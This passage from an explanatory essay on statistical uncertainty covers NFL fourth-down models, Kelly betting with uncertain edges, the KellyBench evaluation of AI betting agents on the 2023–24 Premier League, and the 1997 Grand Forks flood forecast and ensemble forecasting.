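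That percentage fell to 31% with half as many games and rose to 84% with twice as many. An analyst who drops older seasons because the sport has changed therefore loses more than half of the information. Real football also has far more situations than a four-yard field, so Brill and colleagues expect its effective sample to be smaller still.

They next tested the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty. The analyst draws a new data set at random from the old one, with some items repeated and others left out, and refits the model. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the estimates form a 90% interval. In the simulation, they could count how often these intervals contained the true win probability.

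| What the analyst redraws | Intervals containing the truth | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 |
| The same, with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, all four rows imply a typical error of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the options on many fourth downs. Drawing single plays gives the worst intervals because it treats plays from the same game as independent. In cricket, where about 120 balls of an innings share one result, *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) puts the understatement of uncertainty at a factor of roughly √120, or about eleven, in the extreme case where the later balls add no new information.

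Brill and colleagues found the 35% by trying different settings and checking each against the known probabilities. That check is impossible with real games, because their true probabilities are unknown. They suggest tuning the method on a very detailed simulator of real football instead, but most such simulators are trade secrets, and one analyst told them his had taken eight months to build. Even the tuned intervals contained the true chance only about 85% of the time when it was near 30% or 70%, where a game is still open and tactics matter.

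A simulator fitted to the outcomes of single plays could also replace the win-probability model. Each play would then count as a separate observation, but the simulator would need stronger assumptions about how plays add up to a game. Such assumptions can make predictions worse. In the cricket paper, a model that works backwards from the end of the innings predicted winners less well than a simple regression on the required scoring rate alone.

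### New England's fourth and three

To measure the uncertainty in real fourth-down decisions, Brill and colleagues resampled games from the 2006–2021 seasons and then, within each game, drives (the spells when one team keeps the ball). They did this 101 times and refitted the whole decision model each time, which gave 101 estimates of the gain from the recommended option on every fourth down. The sixth-lowest and sixth-highest estimates form a 90% interval for the gain. The researchers also calculated the share of the 101 models in which the original recommendation was still the best option. They called a recommendation confident if this share was at least 83%, uncertain if it was below 67%, and "lean" in between. Of the fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had a confident recommendation and 27% had an uncertain one.

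One of the uncertain cases came in November 2023, when the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points in the third quarter. They needed three yards for a first down and were 17 yards from the end zone.

| Option | Chance of success | Chance of winning after success | After failure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |

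The estimated gain from going for it is 1.1 percentage points, but the interval runs from −4 to 5, and kicking was better in 44% of the refitted models. Baldwin's model estimated a gain of 3.6 points on the same play and rated the recommendation as strong.

Separately, the play has outcome variance. Going for it leaves New England with either a 49.9% or a 32.5% chance of winning, a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the field goal. A coach who only wants to win should ignore that difference, because the overall figures already include both results, but coaches seem not to ignore it. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) looked for the attitude to risk that best explains their fourth-down choices from 2014 to 2022, and found that they act as if maximising a low quantile of the next situation's value. A coach who judged each option by its 20th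 percentile would kick, because that figure is 40.6% for kicking and 32.5% for going for it. Brill and colleagues estimate that a typical coach would have kicked here 85% of the time.

### One share or two ends of an interval

Brill and colleagues prefer the share of models that favor a decision to the interval as a guide for coaches. The share is one number instead of two, and intervals can be hard to compare. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether an interval of −3 to 5 is a weaker case for going for it than one of −1 to 3. A coach can also use the share more directly to decide what to do.

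But the share doesn't show how much is at stake. If the estimated gains follow a bell curve, the share depends only on their mean divided by their standard deviation, just as a favourite's chance of winning depends on μ/σ. A mean gain of 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a share of 60%, as does a mean of 1 point with a standard deviation of 4. The first choice hardly matters, but the second could easily gain or lose several points.

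Kicking can be the better choice even when most of the models favour going for it. Suppose going for it gains one point in 60% of the models and loses three in the other 40%. The average gain is −0.6 points, so the coach should kick.

A large estimated gain doesn't guarantee that a decision will be better in a high share of the refitted models. When the Chicago Bears faced the New York Jets in 2022, the original model estimated that a field goal was better by 4.2 points, but the kick was better in only 60% of the refitted models, with an interval of −2 to 5. For a Baltimore punt against the Jets, the estimated gain was only 1.3 points, but the interval was 0 to 3 and the recommendation was confident. About a fifth of recommendations with an estimated gain under one point were also confident.

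The share is also not the probability that the recommendation is right. Refitting the same kind of model to redrawn games shows the effect of chance in the data, but an error in the model's design carries over into every refit. *Functions to Calculate Optimal Fourth Down Decisions in the National Football League* (Baldwin, 2026) describes a new option in Baldwin's software that refits the model 200 times and reports the share and an 80% interval. The change log from nflverse, which publishes the software, also describes a rebuilt model of the chance of gaining the yards needed. The old model, trained on plays from 2014 to 2019, predicted success on 52% of fourth-down attempts from 2020 to 2026, when teams succeeded on 57%. Redrawing the 2014–2019 games would not have revealed that change. With this and other revisions, the software recommended going for it on 48% of fourth downs in the first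 nine weeks of the 2026 season, up from 43% before the revisions, so at least one recommendation in twenty must have changed.

### The coach has to choose anyway

Brill and colleagues think analysts should not recommend an option when their result is uncertain. But the coach still has to choose before the play clock runs out, and a coach who ignores a doubtful recommendation to go for it will kick.

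Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, make this argument about medical decisions. They imagine a statistician choosing between two buses to catch a train. From past journeys, he estimates a 70% chance of arriving in time on one and 67% on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He should still take the first bus, since the alternative is to toss a coin. Waiting for statistical significance makes sense when a conclusion can be put off, but a doctor with a patient in front of him has to decide. They think he should act on the best estimate and use the uncertainty around it to judge whether to collect more data.

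This agrees with the earlier result that only the mean of the unknown probability matters for a one-off bet. New England should therefore go for it, as long as 1.1 points is the best estimate given everything the coach knows.

Some decision theorists prefer not to rely on a mean. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) also rejects significance tests for choosing treatments, because they keep the existing treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. It restates a 2016 proposal by Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov to choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice. If the interval of −4 to 5 covers everything possible, New England could be up to four points worse off by going for it and up to five by kicking, so this rule also favors going for it.

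Little is at stake in these uncertain cases. In the data Brill and colleagues used, a team has about 123 fourth downs a season, of which about 33 would be uncertain. Even if following the best estimate added half a percentage point of win probability each time, the team would gain only about a sixth of a win per season.

### Where the spread makes a difference

The spread matters when the coach has information that the model lacks. New England's decision depends on the chance of gaining three yards. The model estimates that chance at 48%, and going for it is better as long as the chance is above about 41.5%. An injured blocker or a play the opponents have never seen could change it by that difference of about 6.5 percentage points. Public data also give the distance only in whole yards, though fourth and one can mean a few inches, and don't include the play the coach plans to call. The Philadelphia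 Eagles' "tush push", in which players shove the quarterback forward, succeeds far more often than an average play on fourth and one.

The weight such knowledge deserves depends on the standard error of the model's estimate. The model estimates that New England gains 1.1 points by going for it, with a standard error of about 2.7. Suppose an assistant's separate analysis puts the field goal one point ahead, with a standard error of two. Weighting both estimates by their precision puts the kick ahead by 0.3 points. If the model's standard error were 0.7, going for it would be ahead by 0.9 points. The model's best estimate is the same in both cases, so here the coach also needs the standard error to choose correctly.

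A coach should be wary of his own impressions, though. In *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, Brill and Wyner (2024) asked nine members of a fantasy football league how often teams succeed on fourth and five. They guessed 36% on average, but the actual rate was 42.7%. A coach who underestimated New England's chances by as much would put them at about 41% and kick.

The spread also matters when judging past decisions, because a critic, unlike a coach, can decline to give a verdict. In September 2024 the Atlanta Falcons, a point behind in Philadelphia, kicked a field goal from four yards out just before half-time. An ESPN analyst said the network's model leaned towards going for it. Brill and Wyner found an interval of −5 to 8 points for going, which 67% of their models favoured, and called the kick reasonable.

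Adding up a coach's doubtful calls over a season doesn't remove the problem, because they are all assessed with the same model. If that model overrates going for it in one situation, a cautious coach will be marked down every time that situation arises. Brill and colleagues therefore rank coaches only on decisions with a confident recommendation. Coaches followed those recommendations 91% of the time when the recommendation was to kick, but only 49% of the time when it was to go for it. The old complaint that NFL coaches are too cautious still holds after allowing for chance in the data, though a design error that favoured going for it would make coaches look more cautious than they are.

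## Betting with an uncertain edge

Unlike a coach choosing among three plays on fourth down, a bettor also decides how much to risk. For a single bet of fixed size, the expected profit depends only on the mean of the bettor's probability estimate. But most serious bettors stake more when they see a larger edge (the expected profit per unit staked), so an error in the probability also changes the size of the bet. As a result, they can lose money steadily over a long series of bets even if their estimates are right on average.

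### The stake that grows fastest

Suppose a bettor has a known 55% chance of winning each of a series of bets at even odds, where a £1 stake wins £1. His edge is 10%. To maximise his average wealth, he should stake all his money on every bet. He would then have about a 1 in 395 chance of finishing ten bets with 1,024 times his starting money, and would otherwise finish with nothing.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the rate of growth instead. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *d* the decimal odds and *f* the fraction of wealth staked. A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + *f*(*d* − 1) and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Since these factors multiply from bet to bet, their logarithms add up, and the average change per bet is

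*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*(*d* − 1)) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The best stake is where the slope of this curve is zero:

*p*(*d* − 1)/(1 + *f*(*d* − 1)) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*),

which gives

*f*\* = (*pd* − 1)/(*d* − 1).

The numerator is the edge, and the denominator is the profit on a winning one-unit bet. At even odds *d* is 2, so the Kelly stake is 2*p* − 1, or 10% of wealth for a 55% chance of winning. If the edge is zero or negative, the bettor should not bet.

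The table shows what happens to the 55% bettor over 100 bets if he stakes the same fraction of his current wealth each time. Wealth is in multiples of his starting money, and "typical" means the median.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Typical wealth | Average wealth | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 1.46 | 1.65 | 24% |
| 10% (Kelly) | 0.50% | 1.65 | 2.70 | 31% |
| 20% | −0.01% | 0.99 | 7.24 | 54% |
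| 40% | −4.5% | 0.01 | 50.5 | 87% |

Even if the bettor knows the exact probability and bets the Kelly stake, outcome variance alone leaves him behind after 100 bets 31% of the time. Larger stakes raise his average wealth, but only because a few extremely lucky sequences dominate the average. His long-run growth falls to zero at twice the Kelly stake. If he bets half the Kelly stake, he still gets three-quarters of the growth that the full stake would give him.

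For small edges at even odds, betting a fraction *f* of the bankroll instead of the growth-maximizing fraction *f*\* reduces the growth rate by roughly ½(*f* − *f*\*)², so doubling the error in the stake roughly quadruples the shortfall.

### A bettor who only thinks he has an edge

Now suppose the true chance is 50% in every match and the bookmaker offers fair even odds, so there is no edge. A second bettor's estimates are right on average but have a standard error of five percentage points. When he puts the home team's chance at 55%, he stakes 10% of his wealth on it, and when he puts it at 45%, he stakes 10% on the visitors. His log wealth falls by about 0.005 per bet on average, so after 100 bets he typically has about 60% of his money left.

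The second bettor's average wealth doesn't fall, because every bet is fair, but a minority of lucky bettors end up with most of the money. The second bettor has about a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, the same as the skilled bettor's chance of being behind. Being ahead after 100 bets is, on its own, weak evidence of skill, since it is only 2.2 times as likely for the skilled bettor as for the second.

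The 0.5% is also a difference in log loss. If a bettor divides all his money between the outcomes in proportion to his probabilities, his expected log growth at fair odds is the bookmaker's expected log loss minus his own. (At even odds, putting 55% on one team and 45% on the other has the same result as staking 10% on the first.) In a true 50–50 match, the bookmaker's log loss is 0.693 and that of a bettor who says 55% is 0.698. If the true chance is 55%, the bookmaker's is still 0.693 but the bettor's is 0.688. A bettor with good forecasts can still lose money if the bookmaker's are better.

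### Why the errors don't cancel out

Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, explains that even unbiased errors in probability estimates harm a bettor in the long run. Outcomes that the bettor overestimates look like better bets than they are, so he puts larger stakes on them.

A bookmaker's margin makes this selection stronger. With an overround of 5.3%, the odds on each side of an even match are 1.90 instead of 2, and a bet needs a 52.6% chance to break even. Suppose the bookmaker prices many matches as even, but their true chances vary around 50% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The bettor estimates these chances with an independent error that has a standard deviation of five points. If he bets whenever his estimate for either side exceeds 52.6%, he will bet on about five matches in eight. His estimates for those bets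 average 56.1%, which would give him an edge of 6.6%, but the true chances average 50.8%, so his actual edge is −3.4%.

His estimates are still right on average across all matches, but 5.3 points too high across the ones he bets on. He knows enough to lose less than a bettor choosing sides at random, who would lose 5.0% of his stakes, but not enough to overcome the margin.

The problem grows with the number of outcomes. If a bookmaker has priced ten horses correctly, and the bettor's errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points, he will overestimate the chance of the horse that looks most underpriced by about three points. A Kelly bettor then makes things worse by staking most where his error is largest.

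The margin also leaves less room for error when the edge is real. At odds of 1.90, a bettor with a true 55% chance has an edge of 4.5% and a Kelly stake of 5%. His growth per bet falls from 0.50% at even odds to 0.11%. If he estimates 55% but is 2.4 points too high, he has no edge.

### How far to cut the stake

Many gamblers stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, most often half. According to Metel, such fractions have been endorsed and used by successful practitioners such as the mathematician Edward Thorp and Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model. A fixed fraction does not adjust for how uncertain each estimate is.

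Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that a bettor who puts an estimated probability into Kelly's formula should shrink the resulting stake to account for the uncertainty in that estimate. They compared several ways of estimating how much to shrink it, one of which is simple enough to work out by hand. In a simulation and on tennis betting data, their shrunken stakes did better than unadjusted Kelly stakes.

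The squared cost of a wrong stake leads to a correction of this kind. Suppose the bettor stakes *k* times the Kelly stake that his estimate implies. Let *f*\* be the stake he would choose if he knew the true probability, and let *v* be the standard error of his estimated stake. The expected squared error is then

(1 − *k*)² *f*\*² + *k*² *v*²,

and it is smallest when

*k* = *f*\*² / (*f*\*² + *v*²).

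If the estimated probability has standard error σ, then *v* = σ*d*/(*d* − 1), which is 2σ at even odds. The factor *d* − 1 appears in both *f*\* and *v* and cancels, so *k* depends only on the ratio of the edge to its standard error. If the two are equal, the bettor should stake half the Kelly amount. He should stake 80% of the Kelly amount if the edge is twice its standard error, and 20% if the edge is half its standard error.

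Suppose a bettor's true chance of winning is 55% and his estimate of it has a standard error of five percentage points. His edge is then 10% with a standard error of 10%, so *k* is one half. With full Kelly stakes, estimation error would reduce his bankroll's growth by about 0.5% per bet, to roughly zero. With half stakes, his bankroll would grow by about 0.25% per bet.

The formula requires the true edge, and if the bettor substitutes his own estimate, the selection effect returns. If he estimates his chance of winning a 50–50 bet at 60%, he calculates an edge of 20% and a *k* of 80%, and stakes 16% of his wealth when he has no edge. Using the formula this way would reduce the losses of the bettor without an edge from 0.5% to 0.23% per bet. A plain half-Kelly rule would reduce them to 0.13%.

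*Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, by Rising and Wyner, derives the same ratio for share portfolios by shrinking the estimate instead of the stake. An investor who puts half the Kelly amount into shares holds the same portfolio as a full Kelly investor who moves his estimate of the shares' return halfway towards the riskless rate. For a bet, the break-even probability takes the place of the riskless rate, so half Kelly on a 55% estimate at even odds gives the same stake as full Kelly on 52.5%.

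Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly does well in practice mainly because it corrects the estimate, rather than because it lowers risk. In 1,000 simulations with 25 randomly chosen American shares, they compared a portfolio based on shrunken average returns with one based on ordinary averages. The portfolio based on shrunken averages lost far less growth, even though it used estimated variances and correlations while the other used the true ones. But average share returns are very hard to estimate, so the gain may be smaller for a bettor who can learn from thousands of similar matches.

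### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian bettor, who starts with a distribution over the unknown chance θ and updates it as results come in, appears to need no shrinkage. For any particular θ, his expected log growth is θ ln(1 + *f*(*d* − 1)) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − *f*). Averaging this over his uncertainty replaces θ with its mean. He therefore maximises expected log wealth by putting his posterior mean, the average of θ given everything he has seen, into the ordinary Kelly formula. As with a bet of fixed size, the spread of his distribution makes no difference.

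Sid Browne and Ward Whitt proved in 1996 that this also holds for a series of bets, with the bettor updating his posterior mean after each one. He doesn't need to adjust his current stake for what he might learn later, because log growth adds up across bets and he learns the results whether he bets or not. Chapman's boxes are different because the gambler can only learn about a box by putting in a coin.

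Both arguments are correct, but they average over different things. Baker and McHale average over the estimates a bettor might make when the true probability is fixed. The Bayesian averages over the true probabilities consistent with his one estimate, which requires a prior belief about how common and how large edges are.

In the example of the bookmaker's even matches, the true chances had a standard deviation of two points and the bettor's errors had one of five points. On average, therefore, only 2²/(2² + 5²), or 14%, of the gap between his estimate and 50% is real. When his estimate is 55%, his posterior mean should be 50.7%. At fair even odds, the full Kelly stake is then 1.4% of his wealth, which is 14% of the stake implied by his raw estimate. The formula for *k* gives the same 14% if the bettor uses the average squared edge over all such matches instead of the edge in one of them.

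The next table compares three rules for these matches, still at fair even odds.

| Rule | Stake when the estimate is 55% | Log growth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly on the raw estimate | 10% | −0.43% | 0.65 |
| Half Kelly on the raw estimate | 5% | −0.07% | 0.94 |
| Full Kelly on the posterior mean | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1.01 |

Half Kelly, the usual cautious choice, still loses money here. The Bayesian bettor stakes much less and gains about 1% over 100 bets, which is all such noisy estimates are worth. At odds of 1.90, he should bet only if his estimated probability of winning exceeds 69%.

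Metel simulated 10,000 races, drawing the true strengths of the factors behind each horse's chances from the bettor's own distribution, so the bettor's uncertainty was exactly right. A bettor who knew the true probabilities would have achieved total log growth of 27.5. One who averaged each horse's chance over his uncertainty achieved 18.5, and one who used only his single best-fitting estimate achieved 18.1. These two results differ because the curve that converts strength into probability bends, as it does in Glicko. Staking half the Kelly amount on the single estimate reduced growth to 13.3.

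One rule in the study added a mild guard against losing bets and scored 18.48, compared with 18.47 for simple averaging. That difference must be luck, since no rule can beat averaging in the long run when the bettor's distribution is correct. Real bettors can't be sure their distributions are correct, and the simulations don't show how they should stake when those distributions are wrong.

### When to stake less than full Kelly

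If a bettor already bases his stake on his posterior mean, he shouldn't shrink the stake again because of the same parameter uncertainty. He needs another reason, such as doubt about the model that produced the posterior. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that his model adds no information to the bookmaker's probability, he should move his own probability 30% of the way to the bookmaker's, and his stake will fall because the mean has changed. If he thinks the model's probability is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, neither the mean nor the stake changes.

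Bets that are settled at the same time can also justify smaller stakes. If five matches kick off together and a bettor has a known 55% chance of winning each bet at even odds, he should stake about 9.6% of his wealth on each. If the 55% is instead an estimate with a standard deviation of five points, and any error affects all five matches, he should stake about 9.3%. He can't update his estimate between the bets, so the second term of the variance formula from the boxes applies, and it grows with the number of matches.

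The bettor may also dislike risk more than logarithmic utility implies. Rising and Wyner show that an investor who is twice as risk-averse as a Kelly investor should hold about half the Kelly portfolio, even if he knows all the probabilities. Baker and McHale also consider other attitudes to risk, including some under which parameter uncertainty should increase the stake.

### AI agents bet on a Premier League season

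In April 2026, the London start-up General Reasoning published *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems handle these problems over a full season. Language models bet a simulated bankroll on the 2023–24 Premier League, working as agents that wrote and ran their own programs.

Each agent had match records going back to 1993, bookmakers' odds from 2002 and player statistics from 2008. On each of the season's 120 matchdays, it saw the fixtures and the odds close to kick-off. It could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals, and it had to place at least one bet, which could be as small as a penny. It received the results and new statistics before the next matchday. Its score was the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, so the Kelly stake was best for an agent with correct probabilities. The bookmaker's overround was about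 5.3%.

The season had finished before the models' training data ended, so the models might have remembered match results. Grady and colleagues blocked internet access and told the agents they would lose their bankroll if they did not follow systematic rules. One GPT-5.4 agent recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but noted that it had to rely on its model. The researchers found no sign that agents used such knowledge, and the agents' poor results make it unlikely that many did.

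Each of five models was run five times. The table's last column gives the agents' log loss minus the market's on the bets the agents placed, so a positive number means the market's probabilities were better.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
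| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, which is no more than luck would explain. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets. A bettor with no skill who stakes 5% of his wealth on each of 115 bets, with a 50% chance of winning each at odds of 1.90, finishes ahead about 23% of the time, or in five or six of 25 independent attempts.

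The log losses show that forecasting was part of the problem, but some of the largest betting losses had little to do with probability. Nine of the 25 runs had no principled way of setting stakes. Seven runs, possibly including some of those nine, wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. One Kimi K2.5 run wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, then accidentally bet 98% of its bankroll on Burnley against Luton because of a malformed command. The mean returns therefore measure how reliably the models used software as well as how well they bet.

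### Promoted clubs and apparent edges

Luton Town, Burnley and Sheffield United had just come up from the second division. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the match records contained no Premier League games for them. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for dealing with promoted clubs.

On the opening day, one Claude Opus 4.6 run gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions. The odds of 8.0 implied a 12.5% chance before adjusting for the bookmaker's margin. If the run's estimate had been right, the edge would have been 221%. It staked £17 of its £220, a quarter of the Kelly amount, and lost. A Kimi K2.5 run found an apparent edge of 233% on Sheffield United, based on the club's win rate since 1993.

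These are selected overestimates of the kind Metel describes, concentrated on the clubs with the greatest parameter uncertainty. Betting a fixed fraction of Kelly helps little because it reduces every stake by the same proportion, so the agent still bets most on the clubs it understands least. If the agent had also estimated how uncertain each probability was, as Glicko does with a newcomer's rating, it could have cut its stakes on Burnley much more than those on an established club.

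Some agents recognised the problem without solving it. A GLM-5 run realised that its edge on Luton came from missing data and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United. Several Claude runs judged their own figures for promoted clubs implausible but followed them anyway. One GPT-5.4 run used a model that ignored unfamiliar club names and relied on the bookmaker's odds. Grady and colleagues call this an elegant non-solution, but it is close to what a Bayesian with no information of their own would do.

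After its opening losses, the Claude run that had backed Burnley rebuilt its model to combine predicted goals with the bookmaker's probabilities, much as Benter had combined his model with the public odds in Hong Kong. Its bankroll then recovered from £135 to £219. One run's recovery could easily be luck, but the change was right for an agent whose log loss was worse than the market's.

### Did adapting help?

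Agents received new data after every matchday, so they could re-estimate team strengths and change strategy when they were losing. Average losses were 11.1% for runs that adapted fully, 49.6% for those that adapted partially, and 70.0% for those that did not adapt. Grady and colleagues write that most runs never updated their model after fitting it, though they counted this failure in only 7 of 25 runs.

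This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the stronger models did most of the adapting. GPT-5.4 adapted in all five runs and Kimi K2.5 hardly at all, but the two also differed in many other ways. Comparing runs of the same model removes those differences but leaves very few cases. The one Gemini run that retrained its model every day gained 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. But Claude's most profitable run kept the same system all season.

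Some kinds of adaptation also respond to noise. The GPT-5.4 run with the worst return, −32.9%, tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most so far. After a few dozen bets, the leading rule is mostly the luckiest one. Another GPT-5.4 run compared its log loss with the market's (0.974 against 0.971), concluded that it had no edge, and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. Comparing log loss is less noisy than comparing profits because it uses the probability behind each bet as well as the result.

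### Three runs or five

Grady and colleagues first published KellyBench with three runs per model. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reported on that version, which covered eight AI systems. Press reports put Claude Opus 4.6 first with three runs per model, but GPT-5.4 led with five.

The order of the top two means little because returns varied so much between runs. Claude's five returns were +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, −44.7% and about −19%, the last calculated from the mean. Their standard deviation is 24 points, so the mean of −11.2% has a standard error of 11 points. GPT-5.4's standard error must be at least as large, judging from its best and worst runs. The gap between the two means is 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 16 points.

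A single bet put GPT-5.4 ahead. After losing ten bets in a row in its best run, the agent staked £8.64 on Arsenal's match with Aston Villa at odds of 10.0 and received £86.40, including the stake. Without that payout, the run would have ended at least 5% down instead of 34% up, and GPT-5.4's average would have been about −16% or worse, behind Claude's.

Even these standard errors are too small for judging how the models would do in another season, because all the runs bet on the same 380 matches. The 2023–24 season had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97, so agents that tended to back draws were unlucky together. More runs of the same season would average out the differences between agents' choices but not this shared luck. Grady and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their significance tests, which treat each matchday of each run as a separate observation. Even so, the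 tests find no significant difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude (*p* = 0.21). The gap between Claude and the bottom two models is far larger and is clearly significant in these tests.

The researchers also simulated 50,000 seasons for Claude, each time choosing one of its five runs at random and resampling that run's matchday returns. About a third of these seasons ended in profit. This share is much more informative than the mean of −11.2%, though the simulation still uses only the results of one real season.

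The human results are just as uncertain. A bettor with two years' experience of football models spent a week on the task and made 5.1% from 39 bets. By his own model's probabilities, he had a 38% chance of losing money on those bets. A deep-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. A standard version of the Dixon and Coles model lost 15.4%, which was a better result than three of the five AI models achieved. Each of these results comes from a single attempt. A bettor with a true 55% chance at odds of 1.90 would typically need about 1,800 bets, or nearly five seasons of betting on every match, before his win rate was two standard errors above break-even.

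Developers have since released stronger models than the five in the table. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models lead the capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The five-run KellyBench results include neither model, so they can't show whether current models would still lose money.

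## Weather forecasts graded on their spread

The betting agents lost money on promoted clubs because they treated very uncertain estimates as firm. In 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned its flood defences around a river forecast that many people had also treated as firm.

At the end of February that year, the US National Weather Service published two figures for the spring crest of the Red River at East Grand Forks, on the opposite bank. The river would reach 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if the usual amount did. City officials added a three-foot buffer and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). Levees failed on 18 April, and the river eventually crested at 54.35 feet. Damage in the two cities came to about $3.6 billion, and FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The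 Numbers* (2022) records that 90% of Grand Forks residents evacuated.

None of the forecasts gave a margin of error, but the Weather Service could have worked one out from its own records. The National Research Council puts the error in earlier floods at East Grand Forks at about 10%, or 5 feet for a 49-foot crest. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of its review of the flood, reports that the river had reached or passed the higher figure given in 6 of 12 outlooks since 1980. The 49-foot figure was therefore roughly a median, with about an even chance of a higher crest.

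Few people read it that way. The policy researcher Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers a month after the flood, and Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes his findings. Some had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the ends of a range, some took 49 as a maximum, and others thought the crest would be exactly 49. Many residents also found the 49-foot figure reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, and the city had survived that flood.

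If the 5 feet is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve around 49 feet, the river had a 27% chance of passing 52 feet and a 14% chance of reaching 54.35 feet. Under a simple decision rule, full protection against a crest above 52 feet was worth buying if it cost less than 27% of the damage it would prevent, but someone who believed 49 feet was the maximum would have paid nothing for it.

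Even a 5-foot margin would have been partly a guess, because most of the error had little to do with the weather. Forecasters estimate the flow of water, then convert it to a height using a curve based on past measurements. The 1997 flood went beyond the top of that curve, so they had to extend it. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* attributes 3.2 feet of the 3.8-foot error in the modelled crest to the river's very gentle slope (2.0 feet), bridges (0.8) and a peak in the flow that the model missed (0.4). Records of smaller floods could not have shown how wrong the extended curve was. At the other forecast points on the river, the crest came within a foot or two of the outlook.

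### Many runs instead of one

The Weather Service already had a way to forecast a range of possible crests. It used this method on the Des Moines River in the spring of 1997 but had not yet set it up for the Red River. The method is a form of ensemble forecasting, in which forecasters run a model many times under slightly different conditions and treat the spread of the results as the forecast's uncertainty.

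Weather forecasters run a model many times because nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small errors at the start can grow into large ones within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physics model 50 times, each from a slightly altered starting state. If 15 of the 50 runs have rain in Paris on Saturday, the chance of rain is 30%. For a quantity such as temperature, the standard deviation of the 50 values is called the spread. It varies from day to day, unlike a fixed margin based on past errors, because some weather patterns are easier to predict than others.

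An ensemble accounts for uncertainty only in the things its designers vary. A river ensemble that varied rain and temperature but used one curve to convert flow to height would have missed most of the 3.8-foot error at Grand Forks. ECMWF allows for errors in its starting data, and it also allows for errors in its model by adding random changes to the calculations during each run.

### Checking the stated spread

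Judging whether a forecaster's spread is right takes more than one forecast, but a few hundred are enough. The simplest check is whether the average spread roughly equals the typical error of the ensemble's mean. A larger spread means the forecaster is underconfident, and a smaller one means overconfidence.

The rank histogram is a more detailed check, which counts how often the true value falls in each position among the sorted runs. Fifty runs leave 51 slots: one below all the runs, one above, and 49 in between. If the truth behaves like one more run, it should land in each slot equally often, so the histogram should be flat and the two outer slots should together hold 2/51, or about 4%, of the results. If the spread is half as large as it should be, they will hold about 27%, and the histogram will be U-shaped.

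Calibration alone is as weak a test here as it was with the boxes. A forecaster who uses the temperatures from past years as his ensemble for every 5 June will pass both checks, but his forecasts will be useless for planning a picnic. Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery therefore proposed in 2007 that a forecaster should make his distribution as sharp, or narrow, as he can while keeping it calibrated.

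They also showed that a flat histogram can hide errors that cancel out. One of their simulated forecasters is always wrong in one of three equally likely ways: his mean is half a standard deviation too high, his mean is half a standard deviation too low, or his mean is right but his spread is 30% too large. His histogram is still almost flat.

### A score for the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, rewards both calibration and sharpness. For a football match's goal total, it is the sum of the Brier scores for the yes-or-no questions of whether the match will have more than 0 goals, more than 1, more than 2, and so on. Suppose a forecaster expects 2.7 goals and uses a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare events. He gives "yes" chances of 93%, 75%, 51%, 29% and 14% on the first five questions. If the match has three goals, his Brier scores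 on all the questions add up to 0.41.

If his distribution is right, his score will average 0.90 over many such matches. Someone who says "three goals" every time gets a perfect 0 when there are three goals, but averages 1.32.

For quantities that can take any value, the sum becomes an integral, which simplifies to

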